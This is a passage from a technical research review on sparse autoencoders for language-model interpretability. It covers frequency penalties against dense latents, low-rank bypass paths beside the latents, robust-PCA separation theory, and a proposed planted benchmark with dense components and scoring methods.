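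The penalty largely eliminated latents active on more than 10% of tokens. With $\omega_0 = 0.1$, the rest of the frequency histogram kept its shape. At a given L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty, as expected, since training no longer optimises L0 directly, but it still compared favourably with TopK and Gated SAEs. In 2024, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had thought that removing frequent latents might push JumpReLU's reconstruction back towards the level of Gated SAEs, but the loss in reconstruction quality was smaller than that.

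The effect on interpretability depends on how one takes the average. To score a latent, a language model writes a description of it from example passages. It then uses the description to estimate how strongly the latent fires at its peak in other passages, and the score is the rank correlation between the estimates and the true values. Researchers usually average the scores over latents with equal weight, which makes a few dozen dense latents invisible in a large dictionary. Smith and colleagues recommend also weighting each score $s_i$ by firing rate:

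$$\frac{\sum_i \omega_i s_i}{\sum_i \omega_i}.$$

This is the expected score of a latent picked at random from those active on the tokens, so it is closer to what a person sees when inspecting text.

For example, an SAE might have 131,000 latents and an L0 of 100, with 60 latents that each fire on 30% of tokens. If those 60 score 0.2 and the others score 0.8, the plain average is 0.7997 and the weighted average is 0.69. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a few latents, one per input dimension, reconstruct the whole activation, while all the others detect particular pairs of adjacent tokens. The plain average would be excellent even though the token-pair latents, which are easy to describe, contribute nothing to the reconstruction.

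The plain averages showed no clear pattern across the researchers' SAEs, with Gated and TopK slightly ahead. The weighted averages fell as L0 rose for nearly all designs, but for SAEs with the quadratic penalty they began to rise again at high L0. The researchers had no good explanation for this. SAEs with the quadratic penalty tended to have higher weighted scores than standard JumpReLU, while Gated SAEs seemed to do best at low L0. Within every SAE, latents that fired more often tended to score lower, though some of the frequent latents that remained under the quadratic penalty were interpretable.

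The scoring method probably disadvantages dense latents. If a latent fires independently on 30% of tokens, 99.9% of 20-token passages will contain at least one firing. A good description then has to predict how strongly the latent fires, which is harder than predicting whether it fires. A latent for one side of a real, continuously varying signal could easily score badly on this test.

### Pruning after training

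In an earlier and much cruder experiment, a researcher took a trained SAE with 8,192 latents and deleted all 2,041 that fired on more than 3.8% of tokens, which brought its L0 to just under 40. The researcher then compared its loss recovered with that of a separately trained SAE with 32,768 latents and the same L0. Loss recovered is 100% if the language model predicts text as well from the SAE's reconstruction as from the original activation.

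The researcher expected the pruned SAE to recover about 72% and do slightly worse than the larger SAE. It recovered 77.9%, slightly more than the larger SAE, although its reconstruction error was higher. The researcher concluded that frequent latents may disproportionately reconstruct parts of the activation that don't matter to the model's computation, and suggested training with too weak an L1 penalty and then pruning.

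The experiment can't establish this, though it is a reasonable lead. The deleted latents accounted for at least 78 active latents per token, so the original SAE was far denser than the pruned one. A quarter of the original dictionary was above the cutoff, and most of these latents may have fired well below the 10% rate usually used to define a dense latent. The two SAEs also differed in width and training, and a stronger L1 penalty in the larger one would have shrunk its values and raised the model's loss. A better control would delete latents that fire less often but explain the same amount of variance.

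Even a clean result would show a signal's importance, not its origin. A signal can be present on every token and still have little effect on the average prediction, as is the case for weakly read directions near the end of a model.

### The case against suppression

The commenter who warned that splitting up the axes of a dense subspace could make an SAE less faithful to the model also objected that the penalty is ad hoc. An L0 penalty relates to the length of the shortest description of the activations, but the commenter saw no comparable reason to care about the spread of firing rates.

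Considering description length strengthens the second complaint. By information theory, recording whether a latent fires on each token takes 0.88 bits per token, or 2.9 bits per firing, for a latent active on 30% of tokens. For one active on 1%, it takes 0.08 bits per token, or 8.1 bits per firing. Recording the size of the activation takes extra bits in both cases. Each firing of a frequent latent therefore takes fewer bits to describe than a firing of a rare one, yet the quadratic penalty penalises it more.

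The researchers largely accepted the first complaint. In one reply, they said it was "pretty plausible" that something pathological was happening, and that they had released the method as an idea for others, not as an improvement they were confident in. Smith and colleagues had already written that frequent latents might represent meaningful directions, or that only some of them might be legitimate. They also warned that the penalty might split a frequent latent into several rarer ones that were just as uninterpretable, and thought this could be happening in Gated SAEs too. They had not tested the new SAEs on steering or probing.

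On the second complaint, another reply argued that ad hoc training methods have often worked well in machine learning, provided the evaluation measures what matters. The commenter agreed with the principle but doubted that automated interpretability scores meet that condition. The experiment on Gemma 2 9B cannot settle this disagreement because nobody knows that model's true variables. The later retraining test, which removed the dense subspace from the activations, strengthens the first complaint by showing that dense latents depend on structure in the data.

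The penalty looks much better when a latent is dense because of leakage, as GPT-2's first-token latent probably was. A higher threshold would remove the small, spurious values with little increase in reconstruction error. The latent would then fire less often, so its penalty would fall and the large values would remain.

### One planted dense direction

In planted data, the true variable is known. Let the dense term be $tu$, where $u$ is a unit vector and $t$ is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, independent of the sparse features. An antipodal pair of latents represents it, with each member firing when its value exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Each then fires at a rate $q = \Phi(-\theta/s)$. Dropping a firing of size $\theta$ adds $\theta^2$ to the squared error, so the best threshold satisfies

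$$\theta^2 = \lambda\left(1 + \frac{2q}{\omega_0}\right).$$

For a very rare latent the right-hand side is just $\lambda$, which makes $\sqrt\lambda$ a natural unit for the strength of the dense direction. Solving the equation gives the firing rate of each latent in the pair and the share of the variance of $t$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct:

| $s / \sqrt\lambda$ | L0 penalty | Quadratic, $\omega_0 = 0.1$ | Quadratic, $\omega_0 = 0.01$ |
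|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% rate, 20% lost | 6% rate, 49% lost | 2% rate, 78% lost |
| 2 | 31% rate, 3% lost | 16% rate, 21% lost | 5% rate, 56% lost |
| 5 | 42% rate, 0.2% lost | 30% rate, 4% lost | 14% rate, 24% lost |
| 20 | 48% rate, under 0.1% lost | 44% rate, 0.1% lost | 34% rate, 2% lost |

The pair never disappears, because reconstructing very large values of $t$ always reduces the loss. If the direction is strong, the latents remain dense, but if it is weak, the penalty turns them into two rare latents that fire only on extreme values, and most of the signal goes into the reconstruction error. The pair drops below the 10% cutoff only if $s$ is less than about $1.35\sqrt\lambda$ for $\omega_0 = 0.1$, or about $3.6\sqrt\lambda$ for $\omega_0 = 0.01$. These figures assume that $\lambda$ is fixed. Lowering $\lambda$ to restore the original L0 would preserve more of the signal.

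Splitting the pair would greatly reduce the combined error and penalty if it were possible. At $s = 5\sqrt\lambda$ and $\omega_0 = 0.1$, the pair's total is $3.3\lambda$ per token. If ten latents could share each side equally, with exactly one firing whenever the original would have, the total would fall to $1.7\lambda$.

But latents that respond only to $t$ cannot share a side in this way. Each fires whenever $t$ exceeds its own threshold, so the one with the lowest threshold fires whenever any other does. That latent fires as often as the original one, and the others only add to the penalty.

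To split the direction, the SAE needs another signal to determine which latent fires. Suppose a latent's encoder direction is $u + \beta d_j$, where $d_j$ is a sparse planted feature with a nearly constant coefficient. With a large $\beta$ and a suitable negative bias, the latent fires only when feature $j$ is present and $t$ is positive, and its value still follows $t$. Its top examples would all contain feature $j$, so a description of that feature might score well, but $t$ would be split across many latents. Suppression could therefore raise interpretability scores while moving the SAE away from the true variables.

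A clean split of this kind needs a set of features with exactly one present on each token. Independent planted features don't meet that condition, so in a planted test with one dense direction, the main effect should be that the SAE leaves weak values of $t$ unreconstructed. Real text has many sets that come close, such as parts of speech. Splitting is also easier when the dense subspace has several dimensions, because the SAE can add latents in intermediate directions, each with a high threshold.

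On Gemma 2 9B, the penalty reduced reconstruction quality only slightly, which suggests that it did not simply discard a large dense signal. The dense signals may have been split, or they may have held little variance to begin with. Measuring the error within the dense subspace of a standard SAE would help distinguish these explanations.

Google DeepMind has since used a frequency penalty on a much larger scale. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Their main penalty keeps L0 near a target, and a second penalises latents that fire often. An aggressive version of the second penalty eliminated every latent that fired more than 10% of the time. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, all the released models used a frequency penalty that prevented frequent latents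 from forming. In the SAEs that McDougall and colleagues scored, on Gemma 3 1B, more frequent latents were still slightly less interpretable, so this tendency also exists among latents that are not dense. These SAEs lack dense latents because of how they were trained, so the absence is not evidence that Gemma 3 lacks dense signals.

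## Giving the dense part its own low-rank path

A frequency penalty raises the loss for representing a dense signal. Deng and colleagues instead give the dense signal a separate path, so representing it uses no latents. They hypothesise that activations contain a low-rank dense component that the model needs but that has no useful sparse decomposition. On this view, an ordinary SAE learns many of its dense latents because it has to represent this component with a sparse code.

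### A linear bottleneck beside the latents

The path compresses each activation to $r$ numbers and expands them back to full size. If $A$ is an $r \times D$ matrix and $B$ is a $D \times r$ matrix, the simplest version of the combined reconstruction is

$$\ell = BA(x - b_{dec}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{dec} + \ell + W_{dec} f,$$

where the latents $f$ encode the remainder, $x - b_{dec} - \ell$. Training can minimise the usual squared error over both parts at once, which leaves gradient descent to divide the activation between them. An experimenter can also fix $A$ and $B$ beforehand, for example to the strongest principal components, and train only the SAE. Deng and colleagues add their path to BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs and describe it as absorbing dense structure before the sparse reconstruction.

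The path has to be narrow because with $r = D$ it could copy every activation exactly, leaving nothing for the latents to reconstruct. With $r = 24$ it can carry 24 of Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, which could otherwise take up to 24 active latents per token to represent.

Squared error favours using the low-rank path for any direction that has high variance or would otherwise need an active latent on many tokens, whether or not the signal there is dense. In SynthSAEBench, for example, a path that absorbed the direction of the most frequent planted feature would free an average of 0.4 active latents per sample and also reconstruct whatever else varies along that direction. This would lower the error at the same L0, so a path of rank 24 would probably absorb many of the most frequent features.

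The SAE could then lose about fifteen dense latents that it should have learned, yet its count of dense latents would improve. MCC would barely change, because fifteen latents are only 0.4% of a dictionary of 4,096, and the freed latents might improve recovery of other features.

### Results on Gemma 2 2B

At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a rank-24 path reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. At matched sparsity, both SAE designs also improved on sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation. The latter test removes the latents most closely linked to one attribute and checks that classifiers for other attributes still work. Deng and colleagues report that the path absorbs the top principal components and outlier dimensions.

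They then removed this component from the model's activations. The model's cross-entropy, its average loss when predicting the next token, rose to 7.5 times its normal value. Removing the top 24 principal components instead raised it to only 2.8 times normal, even though they span almost the same subspace as the component.

The larger figure is strong evidence that later layers depend on the component, but it is a poor measure of how much information the component carries. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a model that gave them all equal probability would have a cross-entropy of about 12.5 nats. If the intact model scores 2.5 nats, a plausible value for web text, the altered one scores about 19, which is far worse than uniform guessing. The later layers must therefore be producing confident errors from inputs unlike any in training. Replacing the component with its average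 would better test how much information it carries. Replacing massive activations with their averages did little harm, whereas setting them to zero did severe damage.

The gap between 7.5 and 2.8 could have a geometric cause, because a learned path can read from one set of directions and write to another. For example, a path in two dimensions might read the sum of both coordinates and write it to the first. For the activation (0, 3), its output is (3, 0), and subtracting this leaves (−3, 3), which has a signal along the first coordinate where there was none. Deleting the first coordinate would have left (0, 3) unchanged. If the ablation subtracts the path's output, some of the extra damage may arise this way. Otherwise, the small difference between the two subspaces must have a large effect on the model. Deleting everything in the span of $B$ would help decide between these explanations.

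### Topic information in the path

Deng and colleagues also classified the topics of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Accuracy was 98.7% on the intact activations and fell to chance when they removed the absorbed component. Ablating 2,048 latents aligned with topic left accuracy almost unchanged.

This result is the most worrying one if the path is meant to carry only signals with no sparse decomposition. Topics belong in the generator's sparse sum, and researchers often want an SAE to separate them. But the averages of 25 topics, once centred, span at most 24 directions, so a linear path of rank 24 can absorb all the differences between them. An SAE would need at least one active latent on every token of a text to represent its topic.

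The low-rank path doesn't separate the topics it captures from one another. Replacing $A$ with $MA$ and $B$ with $BM^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged for any invertible $r \times r$ matrix $M$, so the path's 24 numbers have no preferred axes. Interpreting them would require another method.

The topic result is also hard to reconcile with the better sparse probing results. Standard probing tasks include sorting news articles by subject. If the remainder held no topic information, latents that encode only the remainder should do badly on such tasks. Accuracy may have dropped to chance because the classifier was trained on intact activations. Such a classifier can fail on unfamiliar inputs after a large component is removed, even if the remaining directions still distinguish the topics. Training a new classifier on the remainder would show whether the topic information is gone.

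Deng and colleagues conclude that sparse dictionaries encode the component redundantly. Ablating the 787 latents most aligned with it raised cross-entropy to only 2.9 times its normal value. This supports their claim that an ordinary SAE represents the component inefficiently. It also suggests that the information is spread over many latents, so it is harder to find but not necessarily lost.

### A fixed path for one direction

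Delisle and Tan use a simpler path, which they call a bypass. They compute the first principal component $v_1$ of the centred activations, remove it from the SAE's input and add it back unchanged:

$$\hat{x} = \mu + b_{dec} + W_{dec} f + v_1 v_1^\top (x - \mu).$$

The latents $f$ encode only $(I - v_1 v_1^\top)(x - \mu)$. The path has rank one, and training cannot alter it.

They remove $v_1$ because a TopK SAE has infinitely many ways to reconstruct a single strong direction. It can use one latent aligned with $v_1$, or several partly aligned latents whose other components cancel. For example, two unit-length decoder directions can each have a cosine of 0.2 with $v_1$ and opposite components perpendicular to it. If each latent has a value of 2.5, together they contribute exactly 1 along $v_1$ and nothing else. TopK doesn't favor the single latent as long as the pair fits within the $k$ active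 latents. An L1 penalty does, because the pair's values add up to 5 and the single latent's value is 1.

Delisle and Tan found that each SAE had 38–106 of these partly aligned latents, and that almost none of them reappeared with another random seed. They ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in a second run. Most of the increase in loss came from the latents' components outside $v_1$, which stopped cancelling when one latent was missing. A latent's importance in an ablation can therefore be a side effect of how the SAE happened to represent a strong direction.

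In the models where the problem occurred, the bypass raised the share of the top 50 latents with a counterpart in another run from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK objective did nearly as well on GPT-2, raising the share from 6.4% to 94.9% with almost no change in L0 or error. This change is unlikely to determine the axes of a larger Gaussian dense subspace, because rotating the subspace's antipodal pairs doesn't affect the average penalty when the variance is equal in every direction.

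The bypass also reduced the error outside $v_1$, by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.8–4.9% in the other models. Some of this gain comes from the extra coefficient. When Delisle and Tan reduced the latents from 64 to 63 to compensate, the SAEs kept 99.4% of the gain in Qwen-2.5-7B but only 68–80% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. This control matters more for Deng and colleagues' rank-24 path. If matched sparsity counts only active latents, their design uses 24 more numbers per token than the SAE it is compared with.

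At layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the layer after the one Deng and colleagues studied, the bypass made little difference. The most important latents were already reproducible without it, and automated interpretability scores fell slightly. Across all the models, average accuracy on four sparse probing tasks changed by less than one percentage point. So if the rank-24 path improves probing because of what it absorbs, the gains probably come from directions beyond the first principal component.

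The bypass also confirms that a linear path selects for signal strength. In most of these models, the variance along $v_1$ comes from massive activations, which are a sparse signal.

### Separating low-rank from sparse structure

Statisticians have studied a similar separation problem for matrices. Put the centred activations of $n$ tokens side by side as the columns of a matrix $Y$. With the planted directions as the columns of $R$, the generator gives

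$$Y = L + RC,$$

where $L$ has rank $r$ and holds the dense part, and $C$ holds the sparse coefficients, with one row per feature and one column per token.

Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, treat the case where $R$ is the identity, so each feature is a single coordinate. They recover both parts by solving

$$\min_{L,\,S}\ \|L\|_* + \lambda\|S\|_1 \quad \text{subject to } L + S = Y.$$

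The nuclear norm $\|L\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values and favours low rank. The L1 norm favours sparsity. For an $n \times n$ matrix and $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$, they prove that the solution is exact with high probability under these conditions:

- The singular vectors of $L$ are spread out over many coordinates, a property called incoherence. A parameter $\mu_0 \geq 1$ measures how far they fall short of it.
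- The nonzero entries of $S$ are in uniformly random positions.
- The rank of $L$ is at most a constant times $n / (\mu_0 \log^2 n)$.
- The nonzero entries of $S$ make up at most a constant fraction of the matrix.

The sizes of the nonzero entries don't matter. Incoherence is necessary because a matrix with a single nonzero entry is both sparse and rank one, so no method could determine which part it belongs to. A massive activation comes close to this case because it occupies a few coordinates on a few tokens. *Compressed sensing of low-rank plus sparse matrices* (2020) gives a bound with a similar meaning. The singular vectors of the low-rank part must be more spread out when that part has higher rank or the sparse part has more nonzero entries.

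*Recovery of Low-Rank Plus Compressed Sparse Matrices* (Mardani, Mateos and Giannakis, 2012) extends the result to a known $R$ with more columns than rows, as in a planted test where the experimenter reveals the dictionary. Given the positions of the nonzero coefficients and the row and column spaces of $L$, the decomposition is unique exactly when two conditions hold. First, no nonzero matrix that fits the row or column space of $L$ is also a combination of $R$'s columns with coefficients only in those positions. Second, no nonzero set of coefficients in those positions cancels to zero when multiplied by $R$.

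Recovering the parts without knowing those positions and spaces requires stronger conditions. The dictionary directions must lie mostly outside the dense subspace. This holds fairly well in SynthSAEBench with a random dense subspace of rank 24, where even the worst of the 16,384 planted directions has only about 8% of its squared length in that subspace. The dictionary directions within small groups must also be nearly perpendicular to each other, and no token or feature may have too many nonzero coefficients.

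The benchmark falls far short of these last requirements. With no dense part at all, one of the simpler guarantees that Mardani and colleagues discuss allows $k$ active features per token if

$$k < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\theta}\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the largest absolute cosine between two dictionary directions. In SynthSAEBench, a feature's cosine with its nearest neighbour averages 0.15, so the guarantee covers at most three active features, and the benchmark averages 34. The full theorem also limits how many tokens each feature may be active on. A feature that fires on 40% of samples breaks that limit after about 1,900 samples, because it then has more nonzero coefficients than the activation has dimensions.

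These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. They protect against the worst arrangement of features, and near-perfect logistic regressions on SynthSAEBench data show that its features are readable in practice. The theorems are more useful for identifying what can go wrong than for predicting whether a given test will succeed.

### When the SAE has to learn the dictionary

An SAE does not know $R$, and this removes the condition that fixes each feature's direction. For any list of vectors $a_i$ with $r$ entries,

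$$Ut + \sum_i c_i d_i = U\Big(t - \sum_i c_i a_i\Big) + \sum_i c_i \,(d_i + U a_i).$$

Both sides have a dense part of rank $r$ and the same number of active features, so low rank and sparsity cannot determine how much of each feature lies inside the dense subspace. If the dictionary were known, we could rule out the second version because the dictionary does not contain the direction $d_i + Ua_i$.

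A linear path has less freedom than this. Suppose its output is $UAx$, which lies in the dense subspace, with $AU = I$ so that it passes $Ut$ unchanged. It then also passes $c_i\,UAd_i$ from each active feature. Keeping every feature out of the path would require $Ad_i = 0$ for all of them, which is impossible when the features span the activation space, as they do in SynthSAEBench. Some of each feature leaks into the path, and the best decoder direction for its latent becomes $(I - UA)d_i$.

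If the path reads and writes along the same directions, $A = U^\top$, and the decoder direction typically has a cosine of 0.98 with the planted one. Other choices of $A$ reconstruct the activations just as exactly but can tilt the decoder direction much further. If the components added within the dense subspace have the same length as the features, the cosine falls to about 0.7.

Training usually pushes $A$ somewhat towards $U^\top$. If the SAE misses a feature, it leaves the error $c_i(I - UA)d_i$, which is shortest when $A = U^\top$. An L1 penalty with unit-length decoder directions also favours this choice, and Delisle and Tan's bypass imposes it. This makes a badly tilted path less likely, though correlations between features and the dense signal could still tilt it.

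A learned dictionary may also violate the requirement that small groups of directions be nearly perpendicular, even if the planted directions satisfy it. A single antipodal pair violates it completely, because equal amounts of the two directions cancel. A learned dictionary can contain such pairs, so the sparse part can also represent the dense subspace, and only the limit on the number of active latents discourages this.

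Frequent features can also end up in $L$ when they belong in $RC$. Moving a feature from $RC$ to $L$ raises the rank by one and removes one nonzero coefficient for each token on which the feature fires, so moving a frequent feature can lower the total penalty. Candès and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the nonzero entries are in uniformly random positions, but words, topics and grammar do not occur that way.

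### Other ways to separate a dense part

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, add a linear path to a transcoder, so that its prediction from a feed-forward block's input $x$ is

$$\hat{y} = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{skip}\,x + b_2.$$

They train all the parts together on squared error. $W_2$ and $W_{skip}$ start at zero and $b_2$ starts at the average output, so the initial prediction is constant. $W_{skip}$ can have full rank because the target differs from the input, so copying $x$ would not solve the problem. The path models the linear part of the block's computation.

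Inserting the predictions of a transcoder with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active, raised Pythia-160M's loss by 1.23% without the low-rank linear path and 0.73% with it. Interpretability scores were slightly higher with the path. But transcoders with and without it had similar distributions of firing rates, so the path does not necessarily reduce the number of dense latents. A linear path cannot absorb a dense signal in the block's output if that signal is a nonlinear function of the input.

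*ReSAE* (2026) trains SAEs at several layers after removing structure that the model carries along from one layer to another. On Gemma 2 9B, with 160 active latents, sparse probing accuracy using a single latent rose from 0.786 to 0.840, even though the SAEs explained less of the original variance. Results on targeted probe perturbation were mixed. Under one way of choosing latents, ordinary SAEs scored 0.121 and the new ones scored 0.118, while under another the new ones were clearly better. Whitening also raises probing accuracy while lowering explained variance, so better probing after removing strong shared structure is not specific to a low-rank path and does not show that the removed part was dense.

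Other designs use token order. *Priors in Time* (2025) divides each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a novel part, and assumes that the novel parts are independent across tokens. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for latents that vary smoothly over a text. When the researchers joined a biology question, a letter by Darwin, an article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question, different latents became active for each passage. Some stayed active into unrelated passages, which the paper attributes to the model retaining earlier context. The preference for smooth latents could also cause this lag.

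*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives each latent its own timescale and accumulates its activations into a running state. In Gemma 2 2B, the states of the slowest 1% of latents formed separate clusters for five MMLU subjects, whereas ordinary BatchTopK latents mixed all five. The evidence is a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, which can exaggerate the separation between groups, so it is weaker than a classification score. If the result holds, slow latents could keep topic information in a form researchers can inspect one latent at a time, which a low-rank path does not allow.

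| Design | Separate part | Assumption about that part |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Linear path, rank 24 | It occupies few directions |
| Delisle and Tan | Fixed path, rank 1 | It is the strongest principal component |
| Paulo and colleagues | Linear path, up to full rank | It is a linear function of the block's input |
| *ReSAE* | Structure shared between layers | The model transmits it without computing anything new |
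| *Priors in Time* | Predictable part | Earlier tokens predict it |
| *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* | High-level group of latents | It changes smoothly over a text |
| *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* | Running states of slow latents | It accumulates over many tokens |

Because these designs make different assumptions, they can treat the same signal differently. Position within a whole text is low-rank, predictable and slow, so most of them could separate it. Position within a sentence is also low-rank and largely predictable, but it resets too often for a very slow latent to track. The confidence signal near the output can change sharply from one token to the next, and the last layers write much of it. A low-rank path could absorb this signal if the signal were strong enough, but a design based on slow change would leave it to the ordinary latents, where it would remain dense.

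## Adding dense components to a planted test

The test described here is a proposal, and no published study has run it. Its settings come from published measurements of real activations and from calculations on the SynthSAEBench generator. The test keeps the same sparse features throughout and adds a mean offset, a position curve and a Gaussian subspace, alone and in combination, so that any change in feature recovery can be traced to the components added.

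### The sparse part and the added terms

SynthSAEBench can supply the sparse part. Every condition should use the same planted directions and the same random draws for the sparse coefficients, so that the datasets differ only in the added components. The recommended 4,096-latent SAE suits the main runs because its scores on the sparse data are already known. The most informative conditions should be repeated with a 16,384-latent SAE, since a dictionary that is too narrow blends features even without a dense component.

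**Mean offset.** With only the sparse features, $\|\sigma\|$ is about 28, so an outlier severity $\gamma$ of 1, 5 or 20 requires a mean of norm about 28, 140 or 560. Adding $Ut$ increases $\|\sigma\|$, so keeping $\gamma$ fixed requires a larger $\mu$. If $Ut$ carries 60% of the variance, a $\gamma$ of 5 requires a norm of about 221.

The test should also vary the shape of the offset, placing it in a single coordinate and in a random direction, because the bias may have time to learn only the second. The benchmark's standard training takes about 195,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, which falls to zero over the final third. Adam can move a bias entry by about 49 in that time, so the bias cannot reach an offset of 140 in a single coordinate. In a random direction, the same offset is only about 5 in a typical coordinate, which the bias can reach in about 17,000 steps.

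**Position curve.** Let each sample have a random position $n$ from 0 to 511, and add

$$\text{pos}_n = a \sum_{k=1}^{10} k^{-3/4} \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k (n + \tfrac{1}{2})}{512}\right) u_k,$$

where the $u_k$ are ten perpendicular unit vectors. This curve has a mean of zero and a total variance of almost exactly $a^2$. It has ten dimensions and a stable rank of 2.0, close to what Song and Zhong measured in most layers of GPT-2. A companion dataset should replace the ten cosines with independent Gaussian numbers of the same variances. A difference between the two datasets would show how much an SAE gains from covering the curve with local latents.

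**Gaussian subspace.** Deng and colleagues used a rank of 24 in a model with 2,304 dimensions. The same fraction of SynthSAEBench's 768 dimensions is 8, so ranks of 1, 8 and 24 cover a reasonable range. The table gives the standard deviation of each dense coordinate, which we can compare with a typical sparse coefficient of 4.5:

| Share of total variance in $Ut$ | Rank 1 | Rank 8 | Rank 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
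| 10% | 9.3 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 18 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| 60% | 34 | 12 | 7.0 |
| 90% | 84 | 30 | 17 |

Moving along a row spreads the same variance over more directions. Comparing rank 8 at 30% with rank 24 at 60% changes the rank while keeping the strength of each direction nearly constant.

The combined runs need only one setting of each component: a $\gamma$ of 5, and a curve and a rank-8 subspace that would each hold 30% of the variance if added alone. Testing every pair of components and then all three together would reveal interactions.

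### L0 and centering

The planted features have an L0 of 34, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the L0 of the 4,096 most frequent ones at about 25. The narrow SAE should therefore run at an L0 of 25 and again at $25 + r$, to allow one active latent for each of the $r$ dense dimensions. The 16,384-latent SAE should run at 34 and $34 + r$.

Extra active latents change the scores even when the data has no dense component. Raising a BatchTopK SAE's L0 from 20 to 25 on the ordinary benchmark lowered its F1 from 0.82 to 0.73, while its MCC stayed near 0.75. Each run with a dense component therefore needs a sparse-only run at the same L0 for comparison.

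Every condition is also run both with $b_{dec}$ initialized to zero and with it initialized to the sample mean. Centering should matter mainly when the offset is large. Matching pursuit SAEs need separate treatment because the benchmark's version has no decoder bias, so they would have to use latents to represent $\mu$ unless the experimenter subtracts it from the data.

With five seeds, the full grid requires about 520 runs for each SAE design. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report 15–20 minutes per run on an H100 GPU, so one design would take 130–175 hours on a single GPU.

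### Scoring the sparse features

The usual MCC calculation needs a correction so that it measures recovery of the sparse features only. With 4,096 latents and 16,384 planted features, it pairs every latent with a planted feature, including latents that correctly represent the dense subspace. A rank-24 subspace needs 48 such latents. Each would get a chance match of about 0.15, which lowers the MCC of a BatchTopK SAE from 0.757 to about 0.750. This drop is small, but the standard deviation across seeds in the published results is only 0.0003, so it would look highly significant even though recovery of the sparse features had not changed.

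One can avoid this by excluding from the matching any latent whose decoder direction has more than half of its squared length in the planted dense subspace. A random direction has on average 3.1% of its squared length in a rank-24 subspace, so this rule should rarely exclude a latent by accident.

It is useful to compute the remaining score in two ways, first by comparing the full decoder directions with the planted ones, and then by comparing them after removing the dense subspace from both. If only the first score falls, the latents have the right directions outside the dense subspace, but they have either tilted into it or correctly dropped the part of the feature that lies there. The share of each decoder direction inside the subspace distinguishes these explanations. It should be near zero for a latent that correctly dropped that part and well above 3.1% for one that absorbed the dense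 signal.

MCC uses only decoder directions, so it can miss leakage in the encoder. Precision, recall and F1 against the planted firings detect this.

Reference SAEs help interpret the scores of trained ones. In an audit of SAE metrics, Chanin compared trained SAEs with a perfect SAE and three damaged ones: one with random weights, one with random weights and a threshold tuned to give the right L0, and one with a shuffled decoder. The dense test can use the same controls, with antipodal pairs added to the perfect SAE.

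Training can also start from a hand-built solution. If a sufficiently wide SAE then moves away from the correct dictionary, a wrong dictionary has a lower loss. If it stays there, but SAEs with random starting weights never reach it, the problem is the optimisation.

### Scoring the dense subspace by principal angles

A Gaussian subspace with equal variances has no preferred axes, so a one-to-one match with the columns of $U$ is the wrong test. Suppose the planted columns are $e_1$ and $e_2$, and the SAE learns antipodal pairs along

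$$q_1 = \frac{e_1 + e_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad q_2 = \frac{e_1 - e_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The two pairs reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, even though each learned direction has a cosine of only 0.71 with its planted partner.

Principal angles compare the planes themselves. The smallest principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already chosen, and so on until there are $r$ angles. If the columns of $Q$ are an orthonormal basis for the learned subspace, then

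$$\cos\theta_i = \text{the } i\text{-th singular value of } U^\top Q.$$

In the example, both singular values of $U^\top Q$ are 1, so both angles are 0° and the SAE gets full credit. Averaging $\cos^2\theta_i$ gives a single number between 0 and 1. For two random 24-dimensional subspaces in 768 dimensions, this average would be about 0.03, with most angles between 70° and 90°.

$Q$ is better defined by the latents excluded from the MCC than by the whole dictionary. The dictionary's 4,096 latents span all 768 dimensions, so their span contains any planted subspace and the comparison would be meaningless. To compute $Q$, the experimenter weights each excluded latent's decoder direction by the latent's root-mean-square value and keeps the $r$ strongest singular directions. If there are fewer than $r$ such directions, the missing angles count as 90°.

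Gerasimov and colleagues use a related score to compare real SAEs. They project the latents from one run onto the leading directions of another and record how much of their squared length remains. In a planted test, $UU^\top$ can replace the other run's projection, so the score compares the latents with the ground truth. Agreement between seeds would still be worth measuring because it is the only version of the score available for a real model.

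Principal angles would miss a dense signal that the SAE has spread thinly across its sparse latents. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* offers a suitable check, which is to count how many latents account for 90% of the summed squared contributions within the planted subspace. For a rank-24 subspace represented by equal antipodal pairs, the count is about 44. A count in the hundreds would mean that ordinary sparse latents carry much of the dense signal.

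### How explained variance misleads

Suppose the dense subspace holds 60% of the variance and is orthogonal to the sparse features. One SAE reconstructs the dense part perfectly and outputs nothing else:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.4}{1} = 0.6.$$

In this example, an SAE that reconstructs every sparse feature perfectly but ignores the dense part has an $R^2$ of 0.4. Another SAE has a higher $R^2$ but recovers no sparse features, so explained variance ranks the two in the wrong order for anyone who wants the sparse features.

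It also hides losses when an experimenter compares datasets. BatchTopK explains about 79% of the variance on the ordinary benchmark. Suppose that after the dense subspace is added, the SAE reconstructs all of the dense part but only 59% of the sparse part. Its total is

$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.59 = 0.84,$$

so reconstruction appears to have improved even though the sparse part got much worse. The remedy is to project both the activation and the error onto the planted dense subspace, compute $R^2$ there, and then do the same for the directions outside it.

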